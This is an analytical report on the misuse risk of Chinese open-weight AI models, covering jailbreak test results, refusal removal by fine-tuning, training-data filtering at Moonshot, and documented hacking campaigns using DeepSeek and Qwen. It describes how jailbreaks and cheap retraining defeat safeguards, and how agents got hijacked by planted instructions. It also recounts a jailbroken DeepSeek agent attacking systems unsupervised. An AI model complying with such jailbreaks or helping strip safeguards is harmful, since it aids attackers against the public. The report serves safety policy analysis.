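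The test also doesn't reliably distinguish R1 from Llama 3.1 405B, which resisted two attacks, because a difference of two requests could easily be chance. Meta had published Llama's weights in July 2024, so a downloadable model that would comply under attack was available six months before R1.

R1 was new in combining reasoning similar to that of OpenAI's o1 models with little resistance to the attacks. Most of the attacks also succeeded against GPT-4o, but by DeepSeek's figures GPT-4o solved only 9.3% of the 2024 AIME mathematics problems, compared with R1's 79.8%. Before R1, someone who wanted that level of reasoning generally had to use the o1 models, and about three quarters of the attacks failed against o1-preview.

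The results for hosted models also bear on the substitution argument's assumption that hosted safeguards block people. In January 2025, someone with an automated jailbreak could get most of these requests past GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and so had no need to switch models.

### Harmful requests without a jailbreak search

*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) tested both models on requests closer to casual misuse. The team, from Mondragon University and the University of Seville, used its own tool, ASTRAL, in which a language model writes harmful requests. It wrote 1,260 requests, three for each combination of 14 categories (from animal abuse to terrorism), six writing styles and five kinds of persuasion. R1 gave unsafe answers to 151 of them (12%), and OpenAI's o3-mini to 15 (1.2%).

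This test used the distilled 70-billion-parameter version of R1 because the team's computer couldn't hold the full 671-billion-parameter model. The distilled version is based on Llama, so its refusals may come as much from Meta's safety training as from DeepSeek's.

The team tested a beta version of o3-mini through OpenAI's early-access programme for safety testing. A filter on OpenAI's servers rejected 565 of the requests (44.8%), apparently before they reached the model, and the team counted these as safe. The team had put the same requests to GPT-4 and GPT-4o earlier, when OpenAI had no such filter. Before human checking, the count of unsafe answers was 59 for GPT-4, 79 for GPT-4o and 161 for R1. R1 was therefore two to three times as likely to answer unsafely as these unfiltered hosted models, compared with ten times as likely as o3-mini with the filter.

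The tenfold gap is still the more relevant one for the substitution argument, because a misuser choosing between o3-mini and a downloaded model is choosing between a filtered service and weights without a filter.

All these counts are probably too low. The researchers checked only the answers that GPT-3.5 had marked as unsafe or unclear, so they would have missed any harmful answer it had marked as safe. They also found that R1's unsafe answers were more detailed and easier to classify than o3-mini's, many of which were borderline.

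Academic safety scores for the full R1 come from HELM, a benchmarking platform at Stanford University. DeepSeek reproduced them in a later version of its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 direct requests about topics such as scams, suicide and illegal items, R1 scored 97.5% for safety and GPT-4o scored 98.5%. On a set of prompts that people wrote to provoke an Anthropic model, R1 scored 96.2% and GPT-4o scored 99.1%. By these measures, the full R1 was only slightly less safe than a leading hosted model.

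### Tests by companies that sell AI security

Cisco sells a product called AI Defense, and in its post on R1 it urges businesses to buy protection from third parties. Enkrypt AI and Promptfoo, two smaller firms that published early tests, also sell AI security products.

Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) found that R1 was 11 times as likely as o1 to produce harmful output and four times as likely to write insecure code. Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models* reports that R1 was also 3.5 times as likely to produce material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Ratios like these can look dramatic when the comparison model rarely fails. Enkrypt AI also reported that 45% of its harmful-content tests got past R1's safeguards. If the 11-fold ratio comes from the same tests, o1 failed about 4% of the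 time.

Enkrypt also compared R1 with different models in different headlines. It said in one headline that R1 was three times as biased as Claude 3 Opus, but wrote in the body of the report that R1's bias was similar to that of GPT-4o and o1. A reader who saw only the headline would think R1 was unusually biased, when other models had the same problem.

Promptfoo tested R1 with several kinds of jailbreak. In *What are the Security Risks of Deploying DeepSeek-R1?*, Sauter lists failure rates for R1's ten weakest categories, ranging from 57% for weapons content to 78% for disinformation, with malicious code at 64%. R1's average across all categories must therefore have been lower. Sauter calls R1 significantly more vulnerable than similar models but gives no figures for those models. Sauter also notes that DeepSeek's documentation for R1 contained no adversarial testing results, which OpenAI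 and Anthropic usually publish for their models.

These companies benefit when customers worry about AI models, so there is reason to distrust their choice of headlines. There is less reason to distrust their main finding, because DeepSeek later published much the same result.

### DeepSeek's own account

The later version of the R1 paper includes a long safety supplement. Guo and colleagues conclude there that R1's own safety is "generally at a moderate level", comparable to GPT-4o's. They wrote 1,120 sensitive questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and had a version of GPT-4o judge the answers. They then combined the questions at random with 2,232 ready-made jailbreak texts. The table gives the share of answers that the judge called unsafe:

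| Model | Direct question | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| R1, weights alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V3, weights alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

The comparison with GPT-4o holds only for direct questions. Under a jailbreak, R1 on its own gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. The figures for hosted models include any filters their providers were running, but filters can't explain the whole gap, because V3 and Qwen2.5 are also open-weight and did far better than R1.

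This adds to Cisco's result for Llama. An automated search could defeat the safeguards of almost any open-weight model of the time, but ready-made jailbreak texts, which a misuser needs no particular skill to copy, worked much more reliably on R1 than on V3 or Qwen2.5.

The supplement also gives some support to Cisco's suggestion that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". V3 and R1 share the same base model, so the jump from 36.4% to 85.9% must come from the later training. The suggestion had looked weak before this. ITPro noted that there was no direct evidence for it, and Llama, which is not a reasoning model, had failed almost as often as R1. The reasoning model o1-preview did best of all, so reasoning models need not be easy to jailbreak, but DeepSeek's way of making one did weaken the safeguards.

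Part of the weakness was in the reasoning that R1 displays before its answer. Without risk control, V3 scored 67.0% for safety on HarmBench and R1 scored 35.0%. When DeepSeek hid the reasoning and judged only the final answer, R1's score rose to 58.0%. So R1 often wrote harmful material in its reasoning before giving an acceptable answer, and anyone who runs the weights can read that material.

### Why the risk control stays on the server

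DeepSeek's risk control system first compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If any match, it sends the message and R1's answer to a second model, V3, with instructions that list 11 safety standards. V3 checks whether the answer breaks any of them, and the system then decides whether to withdraw the exchange.

All of this runs on DeepSeek's servers, separately from the model, so anyone who downloads R1 gets only the model that was unsafe in 85.9% of jailbreak tests. DeepSeek published the instructions in its paper and advised other companies that offer R1 to build a similar system, which they could do because V3's weights are also public.

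Cisco's post doesn't specify whether the team ran its own copy of R1 or used DeepSeek's service. The 100% attack success rate suggests that either no such filter was active or the automated search got past it.

The risk control also made the service less helpful. With the control on, R1 refused 27.3% of direct questions outright, up from 5.6%. These questions were all sensitive, so the figures don't measure how often it would block a harmless one.

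Within two weeks of R1's release, *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) called the model's own guardrails "illusory and easily removed". Guo and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can damage them. Murphy and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, hosted models that customers could fine-tune through the provider.

### What an attack success rate leaves out

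An attack success rate describes how a model performed on one test. In May 2026 Cisco's own researchers warned against relying on a single figure. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 hosted models, first with single prompts and then with attacks that continued over several messages. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 18% to 73%, while the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite fell by 35 percentage points. A ranking based on single prompts would have put several models in the wrong order. R1's rates from early 2025 call for the same caution because they came from different attacks, model versions and definitions of failure.

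The rate also counts every failure equally, whether the model produces a song lyric or a working piece of malware. DeepSeek found that R1 did badly on HarmBench partly because it would write out the lyrics of copyrighted songs, such as "What a Wonderful World".

These tests measured compliance. Cisco counted an attack as successful if R1 gave an affirmative answer, whether or not the answer was correct or more useful than a web search. Malware that didn't run would score the same as malware that worked. R1 complied with every cybercrime request in Cisco's sample, yet it solved only about one in six of the Cybench hacking exercises in CAISI's tests. DeepSeek itself warned that R1's reasoning could make harmful plans more feasible to carry out, but none of the early tests checked whether anyone could have carried out such plans.

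The rate also doesn't reflect what an attacker risks by trying. Someone who makes hundreds of jailbreak attempts on a hosted model can lose their account, while someone with a downloaded copy can try as often as their hardware allows.

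## Are the later models better protected, and does it matter once the weights are public?

The Chinese models of 2026 seem to refuse openly harmful requests more reliably than R1 did. Most of them still comply when the request comes with a simple jailbreak, and in government tests they carried out hacking tasks without refusing. Better refusals would stop only some misusers, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals. Developers can provide more lasting protection by leaving dangerous material out of training, so that the model has fewer capabilities that people could misuse. Moonshot did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a modest effect.

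### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek in 2025

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, from September 2025, covered R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. NIST reports that R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for US reference models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three, so V3.1 was no improvement on it.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives different figures, 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the US models. The first range excludes 94%, so it can't describe the same result, and the government's own figures are the ones to use. TechRepublic adds that CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so the 94% applies to the downloaded model, without any filters that DeepSeek runs on its servers.

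The US models in the evaluation were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 and the open-weight gpt-oss. If the 8% is an average over all four, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, about a third of R1-0528's rate. Open-weight models don't have to be as easy to jailbreak as DeepSeek's were.

The same evaluation also tested agent hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login details. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker rather than the victim, so only the jailbreak result bears on the substitution argument. If anything, a model that outsiders can easily hijack is a less dependable tool for a criminal.

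### Direct requests and jailbreaks in 2026

FAR.AI, a research group that stress-tests AI systems, examined two of the later models. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) asked V4 Pro for help with cyberattacks, terrorism and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested Moonshot's model on chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic ran simulated attacks on GLM-5.3's safeguards.

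| Model | Tester | Harmful requests answered when asked directly | Attack success rate under a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | NIST (CAISI) | – | 94% |
| V4 Pro | Struppek and colleagues (FAR.AI) | 0% | 98–100% |
| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues (Anthropic) | – | 64–100% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (FAR.AI) | 0.3% | Up to 99.4% |

The near-perfect refusal of direct requests is probably an improvement on R1's record, but the tests used different questions. Run from its weights, R1 gave unsafe answers to about a quarter of the direct questions in DeepSeek's own test, which covered a wide range of sensitive subjects. FAR.AI's requests concerned weapons and attacks, which are easier for a model to recognise as harmful.

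The jailbreaks took little time or skill. Struppek and colleagues estimate that each of their three attacks on V4 Pro would take an attacker between 15 minutes and two and a half hours. The quickest was a jailbreak that someone had written for an older DeepSeek model, V3.2, and shared on social media. It worked on V4 Pro unchanged and succeeded every time. For K3.1 Pro, one short piece of text, the same for every request, was enough.

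Once someone publishes a fixed text like this, anyone can copy it, and it works permanently on weights that people have already downloaded.

FAR.AI sent its requests to V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own API, so any filter on DeepSeek's servers could have blocked them. Either DeepSeek didn't apply a filter like its risk control for R1 to this traffic, or the attacks got past it. In May 2026, a malicious user could therefore get almost anything out of V4 Pro without downloading it.

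Struppek and colleagues also checked whether the jailbroken model was still useful, which the early tests of R1 had not done. V4 Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, and gave detailed answers to the harmful requests, which makes a high attack success rate more worrying.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its result for GLM-5.3 deserves more caution than FAR.AI's results for the other two models. Fasano and colleagues describe their techniques as simple and report that none of the attacks succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on, which suggests that those models take much more effort to jailbreak. Hosted models can still be jailbroken. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could get past the safeguards of major models about half the time.

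### What GLM-5.2 refused and what it didn't

GLM-5.2, from June 2026, is the main evidence that some Chinese open-weight models can resist jailbreaks. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It tested each model with the requests alone and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreak tended to make the answers it did give less detailed.

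CAISI calls GLM-5.2 "moderately robust" to public jailbreaks, a fair description of a result from 30 requests. Developers can find public jailbreaks as easily as attackers can and train their models to resist them. FAR.AI wrote attacks specifically for V4 Pro, and CAISI's result doesn't rule out that a similar effort would have worked on GLM-5.2. Still, V4 Pro failed against a public jailbreak already circulating for its predecessor, so GLM-5.2 was better protected against the attacks that unskilled people are most likely to try.

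GLM-5.2 was less consistently protected in biology. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but many more than the US models did, and in more detail. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how fully, but didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the result is weak evidence of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

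GLM-5.2 also never refused during ten of ExploitBench's exploit-writing tasks, each of which could run to 300 messages. Unlike the 30 requests, these tasks had no openly malicious framing. CAISI concluded that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with offensive work when a user leaves out such framing.

Security staff also write attacks, to find out how serious a flaw is, so it isn't obvious that a model should refuse this work. But a safeguard that relies on users' stated purpose can't stop a criminal who doesn't state one. Hosted providers have the same difficulty with any single request, but they can partly make up for it by checking the account's history and verifying the customer's identity.

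UK AISI and CAISI both found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or from attacking a simulated company network. They published this on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Moonshot could strengthen the safeguards in every copy only before the release.

UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi also refused nothing when the institute had it attack three new simulated networks. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) adds that the institute ran Kimi as Moonshot offers it to customers, but ran Claude Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled. The two models performed about equally well. An ordinary Moonshot customer could therefore have had the same help from Kimi, whereas an Anthropic customer would first have had to get past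 the safeguards.

### Why anyone with the weights can remove refusals

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict text from trillions of tokens. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data. It changes how the model responds to certain requests but leaves most of the knowledge in place. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge a model has already absorbed is hard to remove or substantially change.

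This is why refusals are described as shallow. A jailbreak puts the model in a situation where its trained habit of refusing doesn't take effect, but the model still has the knowledge. Refusal removal gets rid of the habit itself. The same kind of training that taught the model to refuse can teach it to comply, and undoing the habit takes much less data and computing power than the developer spent on building the model. Casper and colleagues also cite studies in which retraining on harmless material accidentally made models more willing to do harm.

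Developers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. "Unlearning" methods train a model to lose a particular kind of knowledge, or to resist learning it again. The update to the *International AI Safety Report* cites several studies in which researchers reversed these methods by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples. Other methods change how the model internally represents a concept such as violence, but people with the skill to retrain a model can often undo those too. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make the process burdensome.

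Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model is currently cheap. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post about Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3, puts the cost for that model at about $1,200. The figure is second-hand and only a rough indication. It is little more than the cost of one of Lee's Firefox attacks, and a group would have to pay it only once.

Tests that use only prompts therefore give a lower bound on what a misuser can get from an open-weight model, as CAISI states in its report on GLM-5.2. If a model answers 10% of harmful requests under the best public jailbreak and nearly all of them after refusal removal, the 10% applies only to someone who can't modify the weights or download a copy that another person has modified. CAISI tested no modified copies, so its favourable result for GLM-5.2 applies only to misusers who are limited to prompts.

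The bound concerns what people could get, not how many of them try. It is also uninformative for models that fail the prompt tests. V4 Pro, for example, already answers practically everything under a jailbreak, so removing its refusals would mainly save the attacker some effort.

### Whom the refusals still stop

The refusals in an open-weight model have some value, because many of its users never handle the weights. Few individuals have the hardware to run the largest models, so most use whichever version an app or hosting company runs. If that is the original version, its refusals are still in place, and a user who can't get around them with a prompt has to find another host or model.

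The difference between GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matters for people with no technical skill. Both models will probably refuse if such a person asks for help with an attack. If the person then tries a jailbreak copied from social media, V4 Pro is likely to comply, while GLM-5.2 is likely to refuse again, at least if the request is openly malicious.

Hosting companies can add their own protection. Casper and colleagues think it can be very valuable for developers to release filters alongside their weights. A host that wanted to prevent misuse could then use those filters instead of building its own.

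Refusals are least effective against organised groups with money and some technical ability, who can run modified weights on machines they control. These groups are also the most able to use a model that writes working exploits. Better refusal training in Chinese models would therefore reduce casual misuse, but it would weaken the second premise of the substitution argument only for casual misusers.

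### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Removing a model's refusals gives a user access only to what the model already knows and can do. Developers can therefore filter the training data, for instance by leaving out texts on how to enhance a virus. Filtering is the one protection that removing refusals cannot undo, since the user would have to teach the model the missing material.

Moonshot used a version of this for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising during training. According to Maier, it traced the rise to security material in the mid-training data (the selected texts that developers use after general pre-training) and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

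It then measured the effect on an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to produce an attack that runs code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
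|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The score rose by about 48 points from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro. Without the filtering, it would have risen by about 57, so the filtering prevented roughly a sixth of the gain. An attacker who needs a working exploit will still get one in about four cases out of five, although the filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%.

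Even this modest effect is uncertain. All four scores match fractions of 21 to the first decimal place (19, 18, 17 and 7 out of 21), so the test may have had as few as 21 tasks. In that case filtering lowered the model's score by two tasks, which could easily be chance. A test with two or four times as many tasks could give the same percentages, and the result would then be firmer.

Moonshot removed the security material it had identified as the source of the hacking ability, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. Either the filter missed much of that material, or most of the ability comes from general skill at programming and at working through long problems. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, and they give offensive and defensive security as an example. The Kimi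 result suggests that filtering can't limit hacking ability by much unless the developer is willing to make the model worse at coding. Few developers would accept that, because coding is among the things customers most want from these models.

Moonshot's stated aim was narrower than making the model safe. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the company as aiming "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier" of cyber ability. Moonshot added that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The British test is consistent with this, since it put the model level with Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June 2026, five months before Kimi's weights. But staying behind the best closed models is a weak limit when those models improve as fast as they did in 2026. By this standard,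 a developer could release an open model with any level of hacking ability once a closed model had reached it, even though the open model would lack the closed model's system-level safeguards.

### Would the filtering survive retraining?

The best evidence that filtering lasts comes from biology. Casper and colleagues review studies in which filtering the pre-training data greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology. Research also found that filtering made models resist being taught harmful behaviour from a small number of examples. The update to the *International AI Safety Report* also describes filtering as more robust than unlearning, though it calls protections for open-weight models immature overall. Kyle O'Brien, one of Casper's co-authors, led one of the favourable studies.

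The same review also reports failures, including one team's finding that filtering did not work on gpt-oss. Filtering seems to give lasting protection when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but it works poorly against narrow scientific topics and simple tendencies such as writing abusive text. This makes sense if a model can fill a small gap from its other knowledge, but can't do so as easily when a large, connected body of knowledge is missing.

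Filtering on that scale has drawbacks. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also threw out many harmless documents. A more selective filter will miss more dangerous ones, and developers can hardly check trillions of tokens by hand. If the filter fails, they may not find out until the end of an expensive training run.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's filtering looks less durable than that in the successful biology cases, for two reasons. First, Moonshot AI removed material only from the later stages of training. The company describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it presumably retains whatever it learned about security in pre-training. Second, the filtering left the general coding ability that hacking depends on. Restoring the lost ability would mean giving more practice to a model already trained on the subject,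 which should be easier than teaching a model a science absent from its training data. Public collections of disclosed flaws and security exercises could supply the material.

However, reinforcement learning on a model with nearly three trillion parameters takes far more hardware than most criminals have, and more expertise than removing refusals. Moonshot's test compared two models as Moonshot had trained them. It didn't measure how much retraining would close the gap between them, so nobody can infer from it whether undoing the effect of the filtering would take an hour or a year.

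Durability may not matter much in this case, because an attacker whose model already solves 81% of the tasks has little reason to spend money on reaching 90.5%. It would matter more if a developer filtered heavily enough to keep the score near Kimi K3's 33%.

An attacker could also choose another model. In Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash did at least as well as the filtered Kimi. The value of one developer's filtering, like that of safeguards on hosted models, therefore depends on what other developers publish. Regulation could change this by binding all Chinese developers at once. AsiaOne reports that in October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban exporting AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help find software flaws. The proposal was still a draft, and its effect on open-weight models would depend on whether the final rules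 treat publishing weights as an export.

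## What misuse of Chinese open-weight models has been documented?

Since early 2025, investigators have tied DeepSeek and Qwen models to a modest number of attacks, nearly all of them hacking. The attackers include ordinary criminals, Russian state hackers and groups linked to the Chinese government. Most used the models to write scripts and plan intrusions. One operator had DeepSeek run attacks unsupervised, without success. Investigators did not report that the attacker ran a private copy of the weights in any of the cases below. Where they could trace how the attacker accessed the model, it was running on somebody else's servers.

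The table includes one case, at Thailand's finance ministry, in which nobody has publicly identified the model.

| Date | Actor, and how sure | Chinese model | How the actor reached it | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Unnamed criminals | DeepSeek, Qwen | Not reported | Helped write password-stealing malware and spam scripts | One piece of malware; no victims reported |
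| July 2025 | APT28, a Russian state group; moderate confidence | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Hugging Face, a third-party host | Wrote commands for the LAMEHUG malware | Emails carrying it went to Ukrainian authorities; damage not reported |
| January–February 2026 | Russian-speaking criminal or small group; identity unknown | DeepSeek, alongside Claude | A commercial service | Wrote scripts and attack plans | Access to more than 600 firewalls |
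| May 2026 | Lone operator in Zhuhai, China; based on the operator's files and online accounts | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own service | Ran attacks as an autonomous agent | Failed; the operator's manual attacks succeeded |
| June 2026 | Chinese-speaking operators; identity unknown | DeepSeek V4 Pro, alongside Claude Code | A commercial service | Helped rework attack code and make phishing pages | Breaches of Thai and Afghan government systems |
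| June–July 2026 | Possibly Chinese-speaking; low to medium confidence | None identified | – | An AI agent explored the Thai finance ministry's network | Several systems compromised; no sign of stolen data |
| Reported August 2026 | Three groups that TeamT5 links to the Chinese state; no confidence level given | DeepSeek ("likely" in one case) | Not reported | Wrote attack code, helped attack an email system, mapped targets | Not reported case by case |

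### Criminal experiments in early 2025

The first reports came within three weeks of R1's release. *CPR Finds Threat Actors Already Leveraging DeepSeek and Qwen*, from the Israeli security company Check Point, described criminals trading jailbreaks for DeepSeek and discussing how to use it to get past banks' anti-fraud checks. Others were using ChatGPT, Qwen and DeepSeek together to fix scripts for sending spam. Check Point called this a quick shift from ChatGPT but gave no counts.

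Sergey Shykevich, who manages threat intelligence at Check Point, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Eye DeepSeek, Alibaba LLMs for Malware Development* that criminals seemed to be experimenting most with Qwen, although DeepSeek was getting the publicity. One criminal had used Qwen to develop an infostealer, malware that collects passwords and personal data. He noted that infostealers don't take much programming skill, and expected less skilled criminals to be the first to benefit from language models.

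These reports are better evidence of criminals' interest in Chinese models than of harm, and the evidence of fraud with the models is thin. Criminals who share a method on a forum may be exaggerating or trying to sell something, and Check Point did not name any bank that lost money or any victim of the infostealer.

Later in the year, Check Point's *AI Security Report 2025* (2025) described "dark" models, such as WormGPT and GhostGPT, that criminals offer to other criminals. The sellers make them by jailbreaking ordinary models or by modifying open ones such as DeepSeek. The second method would be a criminal use of altered weights. But some of these products are only jailbroken versions of other companies' models, so a buyer may not be getting modified weights.

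### Malware that called a Qwen model

The first well-documented attack with a Chinese model used a model older and much smaller than R1. On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails to government authorities. The senders posed as ministry officials, using an email account they had taken over. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attached malware, LAMEHUG, used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model for programming tasks.

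The LAMEHUG malware sent the Qwen model prewritten descriptions of what to do on an infected computer. Qwen turned them into commands, which the malware then ran to explore the computer, steal data and change the system. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking techniques, calls it the first known malware to build language models into its attack in this way.

A competent programmer could have put such commands straight into the malware, so the model probably didn't let the attackers do anything new. It more likely helped them avoid antivirus software, which often looks for known commands inside a file. Here the model generated the commands only when the malware queried it, so the file didn't contain them.

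LAMEHUG reached the model through Hugging Face, which runs many open-weight models. Alibaba had no control over these requests, but Hugging Face could have cut off the attackers' access and left every infected computer without new commands. The attackers therefore gave up one of the main advantages of running an open-weight model themselves, which is that nobody else can switch it off.

CERT-UA linked the LameHug malware to APT28, a Russian government hacking group, with moderate confidence. Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) points out that the agency gave no reasons. MITRE's summary names APT28 but leaves out the confidence level.

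### Campaigns that used Western and Chinese models together

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), the attacker tried commonly reused passwords on devices whose control pages were open to the internet. The attacker used AI services to write tools, plan the attacks and suggest next steps inside particular networks. At several organisations, the attacker then stole the complete database of staff passwords.

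AWS judged that the attacker had low to medium skill and that an operation this large would previously have needed a bigger, more skilled team. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when a network differed from the plan, and moved on from well-defended targets to easier ones.

AWS attributed the help to at least two commercial AI providers but didn't name them. Risky Bulletin, a security newsletter, reports that outside researchers identified the models as Claude and DeepSeek, and that DeepSeek wrote scripts for exploring networks and extracting the firewalls' settings. The researchers were working from the attacker's own files. CyberInsider describes a program that requested attack plans from both models during live intrusions.

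This case doesn't fit the substitution argument well, because the attacker used a hosted Western model and a Chinese one at the same time. The published accounts also don't show how much less the attacker would have achieved with only one of them.

A second campaign seems to have the same mixture. In June 2026, Hunt.io, a company that searches the internet for attackers' servers, found 13 servers in Hong Kong. Paganini's *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that one had an open directory of 2,431 files, including victims' source code, copied login pages and notes in Simplified Chinese. The attackers had used Claude Code and DeepSeek V4 Pro to find ways around defences and rework attack code. They stole employee data from a Thai government system and broke into an Afghan system for citizens' complaints, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage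 AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). They also attacked companies in Taiwan and stole administrators' passwords through a payment platform.

In the recovered logs, Claude Code carried out the steps while DeepSeek did the reasoning. Claude Code is a program that runs on the user's machine, and users can set it to send its requests to another company's model. If these attackers did so, they used no Claude model, and Anthropic's safeguards could not have blocked their requests. An incident report that mentions a Western tool therefore does not prove that the attackers used a Western model.

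Hunt.io disclosed a separate campaign in September. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) links it to Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek. The targets included an Indonesian ministry and the party archives of Taiwan's Kuomintang.

### The operator in Zhuhai

The most detailed case came to light because the attacker's AI agent made a mistake. Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, published the case at the end of July 2026. The attacker, a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai in southern China, controlled the agent through Telegram messages. In response to one message, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home directory. This put the attacker's scripts, target lists, access keys and logs on the open internet, where Unit 42 found them.

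Hermes, an open-source program, gave the agent a command line and a way to receive instructions. DeepSeek supplied the reasoning, including choosing targets and writing code. Hermes had no safety layer of its own, and the operator had a ready-made jailbreak in case the model refused.

Unit 42 recovered one session, from 7 May 2026, and found no human input after the first instruction. The session went as follows:

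1. The agent picked a recently disclosed flaw in a tool for building AI applications and downloaded a public program that exploits it. It found 84 copies of the tool online, one of them vulnerable. The attack failed because it needed a setting that the owner hadn't turned on.
2. The agent judged the tool too rare to be worth more effort. It compared how widely people used ten types of product, looked up which new attack programs were popular, and chose a flaw in a program for automating office tasks. About 647,000 copies of that program were online, 25,209 of them in China.
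3. It took a sample of about 100 of the Chinese systems, checked roughly 40, and found three with vulnerable versions. The attack needed a web form that anyone could use without logging in, and none of the three had one. The agent scanned more than 50 other systems with the same result, and the log ends there.

The agent failed because of how its targets were configured. A person using the same public attack programs on the same systems would have failed too, so the session is weak evidence that DeepSeek lacked ability. Unit 42 said the attack failed by a narrow margin and warned that targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. However, the agent did not discover any flaws itself, but searched for other people's attacks and tried them on whatever systems it could find.

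Unit 42 also said the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes. That estimate seems too high for a session in which the agent surveyed ten product types and checked which versions about 40 machines were running. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against AI-driven attacks, and its report recommends several of its products.

The operator did the real damage by hand, using conventional scripts to steal data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix network equipment and to run commands on 11 systems of another kind. The two methods together covered more than 460 targets. One was a Malaysian government body, which the operator returned to over several days. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes the targets as Asian organisations. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Unit 42 believes the operator was independent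 of any government.

DeepSeek may have helped indirectly with the manual attacks. The operator maintained a news service that collected announcements of new software flaws, used DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones and sent alerts. Unit 42 doesn't report whether the operator learned of any of the flaws used in the manual attacks through this service.

### Why the Zhuhai operator used DeepSeek

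The operator barely used Claude Code, with only three short sessions in its history, mostly spent testing the connection. The use of OpenAI's Codex is less clear. The operator had given Codex full access to the folders for developing attacks, but had also limited the storage of its responses, so Unit 42 couldn't verify what it did. Unit 42 noted that those folders matched the campaigns that succeeded. An American model may therefore have contributed to those campaigns.

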